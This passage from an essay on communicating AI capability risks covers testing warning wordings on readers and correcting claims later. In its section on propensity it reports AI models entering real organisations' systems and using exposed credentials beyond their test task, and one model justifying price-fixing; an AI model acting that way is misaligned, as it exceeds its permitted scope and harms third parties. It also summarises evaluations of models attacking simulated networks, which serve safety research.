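The expert diagram for the exploit-writing model would show how the chance of a successful attack depends on the model's abilities, who can use it and how quickly companies repair flaws. It should also show which domains the developer has tested. A hospital manager deciding how urgently to install updates needs this information but doesn't need to know how the model works. The same is true of a biosecurity official deciding whether to ask for more tests.

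Before drafting the notice, an interviewer could ask members of each audience:

1. Suppose you heard that a new AI model was dangerous. What would you think that meant?
2. Can you tell me more about that?
3. Suppose the danger is that it can break into computers. How do you imagine that happening?
4. What else do you think this model could do? What would it be bad at?
5. How do you think anyone found out that it was dangerous?
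6. What would you do after hearing this, if anything?
7. What do "exploit", "critical" and "not tested" mean to you?
8. Would you expect this model to be able to help someone make a biological weapon? Why?

The question about biological weapons comes last because asking it earlier could change the other answers. The interviewer should wait until the end to correct mistakes. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn that experts find this hard, so an experienced interviewer from outside the company may do better. They also advise against using focus groups to study what individuals understand, because people hold back beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share.

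### Three outcomes to score

After reading a draft, people should answer questions about the named domain, the domains the draft doesn't mention, and what they would do. The unmentioned domains need two questions, because assuming the model is dangerous there is a different mistake from assuming it is safe.

| Outcome | Question | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| Named domain | What has the company found that the model can do? | Omitting software attacks, or saying that the model has already attacked someone |
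| Domains not mentioned | Is the model better than human experts at nearly all intellectual work? | "Yes" (over-generalisation) |
| Domains not mentioned | Has the company shown that the model can't help someone make a biological weapon? | "Yes" (false reassurance) |
| Action | What will you do after reading this, if anything? | Doing something harmful, or ignoring advice that applies |

The two questions in the middle should offer "yes", "no" and "I can't tell from the notice", because "I can't tell" may be the correct answer. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom generally advise against a "don't know" option because it lets people avoid stating a belief. Researchers can then ask for a best guess and how sure the person is, from 50% (just guessing) to 100%.

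The open questions should come first, because the other questions introduce the ideas of superhuman ability and biological weapons. Two people who don't know which draft each participant read should score the open answers separately. Participants should get the correct answers at the end, because people can later remember a false statement from a quiz as true.

### A worked trial

Suppose that the developer is choosing between two notices. Wording A is:

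"Our new AI model can find security flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Keep automatic updates on."

Wording B adds the sentence "This finding applies only to cybersecurity" before the advice. Both wordings are true. As in the sample label, the developer's biology tests were inconclusive.

A computer assigns each participant to one wording at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance before they read it. A before-and-after survey would be weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk about human extinction from AI. The participants' average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but without a comparison group, readers can't separate the effect of the talk from pressure to agree with the speaker.

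Their survey also suggests testing a warning on newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did, so a developer's own staff would be a poor test audience.

If the developer expects 40% of readers to infer broad superhuman ability from wording A and hopes that wording B will cut this to 30%, the number of readers it needs for each wording is

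[1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356.

The 0.35 is the average of the two expected shares. The 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The trial therefore needs 712 readers. Detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many.

The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

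| Result | Wording A (356 readers) | Wording B (356 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Described the cybersecurity finding correctly | 285 (80%) | 288 (81%) |
| Inferred broad superhuman ability | 142 (40%) | 107 (30%) |
| Thought the company had ruled out help with biological weapons | 71 (20%) | 125 (35%) |
| Planned to keep automatic updates on | 214 (60%) | 210 (59%) |

Wording B reduced over-generalisation by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 17), but it increased false reassurance by about 15 points (roughly 9 to 22). A developer that had asked readers only about superhuman ability would have concluded that wording B was better.

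For every 100 readers, wording B prevents 10 people from making one mistake and leads 15 others to make the other. It is the better choice only if

10 × cost of over-generalising > 15 × cost of false reassurance,

which means that over-generalising must be more than 1.5 times as harmful. That seems unlikely if biosecurity officials will read the notice, because a falsely reassured official might not ask for tests that are needed. The balance could be different for a notice that only the general public will read, since most people can do little about biological weapons in either case.

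The developer should decide how to weigh the two mistakes before it sees the results, preferably with outside help. Otherwise, it could choose weights that favour the calmer wording, which is probably better for sales.

In this example the developer should reject wording B and try a third version that replaces the added sentence with "Our tests of whether it could help make biological weapons were inconclusive." The new sentence should reduce false reassurance but might frighten more people into over-generalising. Testing all three wordings on 356 readers each would take 1,068 people, or somewhat more if the developer adjusts for multiple comparisons.

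### What a developer can do in 48 hours

Developers can't fit the whole method into a two-day embargo, but they can do the interviews and the larger survey months earlier, because people's general beliefs about dangerous AI probably don't depend on the details of one model. Researchers have shortened the method before. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, they had one fact to convey, a person's risk of dying if infected, and studied what people knew and wanted to know without completing every step.

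With that groundwork done, the last two days could go as follows:

| Hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Write two or three versions, and have security experts check them |
| 6–16 | Ask ten outsiders to read them and think aloud, then revise |
| 16–20 | Try the questions on about 20 people |
| 20–36 | Run the randomised trial online |
| 36–42 | Compare the results using the rule chosen in advance |
| 42–48 | Check the chosen wording for accuracy and brief the spokespeople |

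The trial is feasible because the questions are short. Most of the Dutch participants finished a longer survey within ten minutes, and large online panels can probably supply 712 people in a day. With only 100 readers per wording, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to about 22%, but it could easily miss a smaller improvement.

To protect the embargo, the developer can test the notice with an invented company and model. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) asked 960 Americans about the failures of a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that opinions about a real product would not affect the answers. Eight experts also checked which failure each story about the chatbot illustrated, and a developer could likewise ask outside experts to check its list of correct answers.

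A notice from a famous company may cause more fear or more disbelief than the same notice under an invented name, so the trial won't predict how strongly the public will react. It can still help the developer choose between wordings. If attacks have already begun, the developer should publish its best draft at once and test it afterwards.

### Journalists and headline writers

Many people will see only a headline about the notice, so the developer should also test what headlines journalists write from it. It could pay ten journalists who don't cover the company to write a headline and opening paragraph from the notice in 15 minutes. Some should be editors, since reporters often don't write their own headlines. The developer can then check whether each headline names cybersecurity, keeps the main test condition and expresses the right degree of certainty.

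Ten journalists are too few to estimate how often the press will make a mistake, but they can reveal a phrase that is likely to cause one. If several leave out the same condition, the writers should move it into the sentence that states the finding, as in the rewritten sentences about Mythos Preview. The developer can then show the headlines alone to new readers and ask them the same questions, because a notice that is clear in full may mislead people once an editor has cut it to ten words.

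### What a regulator could require

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or regulator appears to have published a test of this kind. Companies may run them privately, and there may be a published one that was missed. Li and colleagues studied which AI failures people recognise, but did not test the wording of a real announcement.

Regulators have paid for similar tests on other dangers. *Explaining Uncertainty* (1994), a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes four studies that used stories, questionnaires and focus groups to test ways of explaining uncertain health risks. But agencies can lose this expertise. *Issues in Science and Technology* reported in early 2023 that the US Food and Drug Administration had disbanded its social science support staff for risk communication, and that its advisory committee on the subject had not met since 2018.

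An AI regulator could require a developer to test on readers any public announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer would publish the versions it tested, the questions, the number of readers and the results for both over-generalisation and false reassurance. The developer could omit details that would help an attacker. In an emergency, it could publish the announcement first and submit the test within, say, 30 days.

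The regulator could require the developer to compare its notice with a standard one and explain any increase in either mistake. It should not set a single pass mark, because a tenth of readers may misunderstand even a very good notice, and some will already believe in superhuman AI. The comparison would also help with true but misleading statements, such as "This finding applies only to cybersecurity", which a rule against false statements would probably allow.

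## Update and correct the claim

A notice that readers understand can still become wrong if the developer changes the model, a better test appears, or the first explanation turns out to be mistaken. All three happened to public claims about AI and hacking between April and December 2026.

### How long a "cannot" lasts

In the evaluation that the AI Security Institute published in April, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the second of the institute's two simulated networks. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones, the first network, in 6 of 10, up from 3.

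The newer version kept the name Mythos Preview, so someone who had followed every product launch could still be wrong about the model. Anthropic's partners had received it in April, so the published limit may have been out of date for them almost as soon as it appeared.

The better score on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result doesn't depend on a comparison, because a single success disproves the claim that a model cannot do the task, however many other attempts fail.

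A developer should therefore date every "cannot", name the version and say what would change it. For Cooling Tower, this might read:

"In April 2026, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that we tested did not complete Cooling Tower within 100 million tokens. A newer version, a larger budget or better tools might complete it. We will test again by July."

Choosing the date of the next test is harder. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. If a task is k times too long for today's best model, this trend suggests that the "cannot" will last

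4.7 × log₂ k months,

or 9.4 months for a task four times too long. The institute's estimate from the previous November, a doubling every eight months, would have given 16 months.

Either figure could have been much too long. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight-hour tasks are 30 times as long, so on the February trend models would have reached them about 23 months later. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been behind the best models of its time. Still, a developer relying on the trend would have scheduled its next test more than a year too late. Testing at a fixed interval of about three months is safer, with an earlier test whenever the version,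 tools or budget changes.

A statement that a capability has not been tested also needs updating when new results come out. In April the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports tests on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the cost of a typical successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

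This answers only part of the April question, and for different models. Zorz lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, the testers had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' defences, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. An accurate update would be:

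Two newer models from another company have taken over a hardened test network that no person was defending. The test did not include Mythos Preview.

The December result also seems to contradict Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which found that the same model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning, neither has to withdraw its finding. Each should list the protections its targets had, so that readers of both can see why the findings differ.

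### From what a model can do to what it does

Anthropic's April technical post described attacks that Mythos Preview could carry out when a user directed it to, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the danger came from people with bad intentions. Evidence about propensity complicated that conclusion, and most of it appeared over the following summer.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face described earlier. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Meta and Google also confirmed cases, and Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models had used basic methods. In August the AI Security Institute reported a case from its own testing in which, it said,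 risks from autonomy and deception appeared in the real world "without specific prompting". The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cyber filters, and it found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

"Unprompted" is only partly accurate for the Anthropic cases. Testers had told the models to break into a fictional target, but nobody had told them to attack the organisations they reached, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. "It attacks when a user directs it to" had become too weak a description, and "it attacks on its own" would have been too strong. Anthropic could have restated its April claim like this:

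"Our models can find and exploit software flaws. In tests without the usual safeguards, some have also entered real systems that nobody asked them to attack, while working on a task we had set. We have found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own."

The restatement matters most to people with no connection to the model. An organisation that had never used Claude could have ignored the April warning about misuse if it thought no one would target it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before its July post, and neither had noticed the activity.

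A finding about behaviour may also be hard to confine to one domain. Anthropic describes the underlying faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, neither of which is specific to cybersecurity. It had seen similar reasoning in a business test, where Fable 5 justified fixing prices. Anthropic thinks behaviour as serious as the intrusions is unlikely in ordinary use, but a notice that mentioned only hacking skill would give readers no way to consider whether it could happen there.

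### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July Anthropic also explained why the intrusions happened. It considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). In their written reasoning, the models often described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it was one.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now judged the behaviour misaligned, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs. It also reported a fourth incident that its first search,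 of about 141,000 test runs, had missed. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts.

This is a good correction. Anthropic identified its old claim, admitted that it was too strong and described the experiments that had changed its mind. It also arranged for METR to investigate independently. Anthropic was still right to publish the July post when it did, since a month's delay would have left other companies unaware that their tests might have the same fault. Its mistake was to publish a cause before investigating it. It could have written "We do not yet know why the models did this", which would not have needed correcting.

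OpenAI instead added new information in dated updates at the top of its original page, where late readers see it first. In the 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that none of the models involved was due for release, which made the incident less worrying for customers. It also disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services, so the incident was larger than first reported. Publishing both facts together helps readers trust that the company isn't choosing only the reassuring news.

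### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

A developer may hesitate to warn if it fears that people will stop listening when nothing happens. The best evidence on whether they do comes from tornado warnings in the United States, roughly three-quarters of which have been false alarms.

In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, so they had to infer it from the casualties.

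Surveys of individuals have had mixed results. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported that, among 804 people interviewed, those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. People's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the real figures for their county. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern states. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether these residents protected themselves, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

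In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, also from 2015, participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions, which suggests that giving probabilities would help in practice.

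The effect of false alarms therefore seems real in some settings and hard to find in others. It is harder to predict for AI, because people hear few warnings about it and can't quickly check whether the danger arrived. Developers have reason to avoid warnings based on thin evidence, but this doesn't justify withholding sound ones.

### Was the April alarm wrong?

It is hard to decide whether an AI warning was false. "Mythos Preview can write working exploits" is a finding about the model, so a summer without major incidents can't refute it. Events can count for or against Anthropic's warning that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users, because that warning is a forecast.

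The forecast drew criticism within weeks. On 30 April Willison (2026) pointed out that the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use it. If no disaster followed the release of a comparable model, the alarm would seem to have been mistaken. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open AI models, later made a stronger version of this argument about the open-weight model GLM 5.3. More than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of change, and he concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April.

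Defenders of the warning reply that precautions worked. OpenAI runs filters on its public models to block high-risk cyber activity, so users of GPT-5.5 may not have had all the ability testers measured. Nobody can enforce such filters on a model that people run on their own computers, but defenders had spent months making repairs by the time GLM 5.3 was released. Neither release created the situation Anthropic had warned about, in which attackers have the ability before defenders are ready.

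Some invented numbers show how much this reply matters. Suppose that someone starts out undecided, giving a 50% chance that models like Mythos Preview are a grave danger. If they are, and nobody takes precautions, she expects a visible disaster within six months with a probability of 80%. If they are not, she expects one with a probability of 2%. After six quiet months, her belief in the danger should fall to

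0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 17%.

If precautions would have cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%, the same six months should lower her belief only to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.98) ≈ 45%.

People can credit any quiet period to precautions, so the reply is convincing only if those who give the warning say in advance what they expect to see and by when.

The evidence that arrived in the autumn was mixed:

- **22 September.** Software companies had been issuing repairs at record rates since June, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks.
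- **3 November.** The Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported.
- **24 November.** The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses under attack was new.

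The year's surge in recorded flaws supports the finding that AI can discover flaws on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of harm, because defenders made many of the discoveries and the share of flaws that attackers exploit barely changed. The November report is closer to evidence of harm. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to attack software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A limited release does little to stop attackers from using either.

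Lambert reconsidered after a run of serious disclosures that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead. He also quoted the predictions he had found exaggerated, including podcast host Rob Wiblin's prediction that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

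Nothing on that scale had become public by early December. But Anthropic's milder forecast is still unresolved, and the finding about the model's ability has held up well. A company in Anthropic's position should publish that assessment before its critics do, including the fact that the disaster hasn't happened.

### An asteroid whose risk rose and then vanished

Astronomers have had to publish a rising risk estimate and then withdraw it. In late December 2024, using a telescope in Chile, they discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid perhaps 60 metres across. Early calculations showed it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January the probability had passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale. The scale rates impact threats from 0 to 10 by combining the chance of impact with its energy. Only the asteroid Apophis, in 2004, had been rated higher.

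NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.004% by 24 February, and the rating returned to 0.

The rise did not mean that the asteroid had become more dangerous. Suppose that its possible positions on the day are spread evenly along a line that includes Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide. If the line is 1,000,000 km long, the chance of a collision is about

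12,700 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%.

When better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.2%. Once further observations shorten the line enough to exclude Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. Most asteroids with a high enough risk to publish that will nevertheless miss follow roughly this pattern.

The drop seems to have brought more relief than accusations of a false alarm, though nobody appears to have surveyed trust before and after. Three things probably helped. Under the Torino scale's definition of level 3, new observations will most likely return the object to level 0, so the warning already included the expected correction. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated the risk separately and published similar figures. Both agencies also kept updating their public estimates while the estimated risk was rising, which made them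 easier to believe when it fell.

An AI developer can copy most of this, except for the expected direction of change. Astronomers were measuring a path that stayed the same, whereas each new version of a model is likely to be more capable than the last. Anthropic's Logan Graham said in May that Mythos would probably look "quite dumb" within a year, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Risk can fall while capability rises if companies repair their software or strengthen safeguards. A notice with one rating couldn't show both changes, which is another reason to report capability and risk separately.

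### A correction procedure

The developer should write the procedure before it publishes the first claim, because it will be under pressure when it needs one. The events of 2026 suggest these triggers:

| Trigger | Example from 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new version, better tools or a larger budget | The May re-test | Test every "cannot" again |
| Evidence of what the model does unprompted | The summer's test intrusions | Tell the affected organisations, then restate the claim |
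| A mistake in the developer's own account | Anthropic's July explanation | Quote the old sentence, replace it and explain why |
| An outside result that seems to conflict | Zero Energy | State whether it covers the same model and conditions |
| The date of a forecast passes | No matching rise in attacks by September | Publish what happened, even if it was nothing |
| Three months without any of these | None | Confirm or withdraw each limit |

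One named person, with a deputy, should be responsible for the claim and able to publish a correction without approval from sales or marketing staff. That person needs a deadline, and two working days is probably enough to correct a sentence. The developer can post a note within hours saying that it is rechecking the claim. Anthropic has said that it will set criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour and when. Publishing those criteria would let outsiders notice a missing update.

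The correction should go through the same channels as the original claim. If the developer briefed banks and hospitals, it should send them the correction and offer it to the reporters who covered the announcement. A separate post is useful for a long explanation, but the original page still needs a dated note at the top because links and searches will keep leading people there.

The note should also give the correct explanation, because a retraction alone leaves readers without one. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read an account of a warehouse fire that first reported flammable materials in a closet. Many still blamed those materials after reading that the closet had been empty, but fewer did so if the correction also offered another cause. Similarly, the correction "The models did not simply mistake the internet for a simulation" would work better with Anthropic's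 new explanation beside it.

Sending every revision to everyone would wear readers out. The developer should contact people directly only when the change affects what they should do, and record the rest in a public change log. The AI Security Institute's separate posts on simulated networks would produce a log like this:

| Date (2026) | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and did not complete Cooling Tower | First publication |
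| May | A newer version completed them in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts | New version of the model |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a hardened network without human defenders, in every completed run | Harder test, different models |

Old entries should stay visible, so that someone who quoted the April result can see that it was accurate at the time. The log should also stay online after the developer retires the model, because people will keep citing the original claim.
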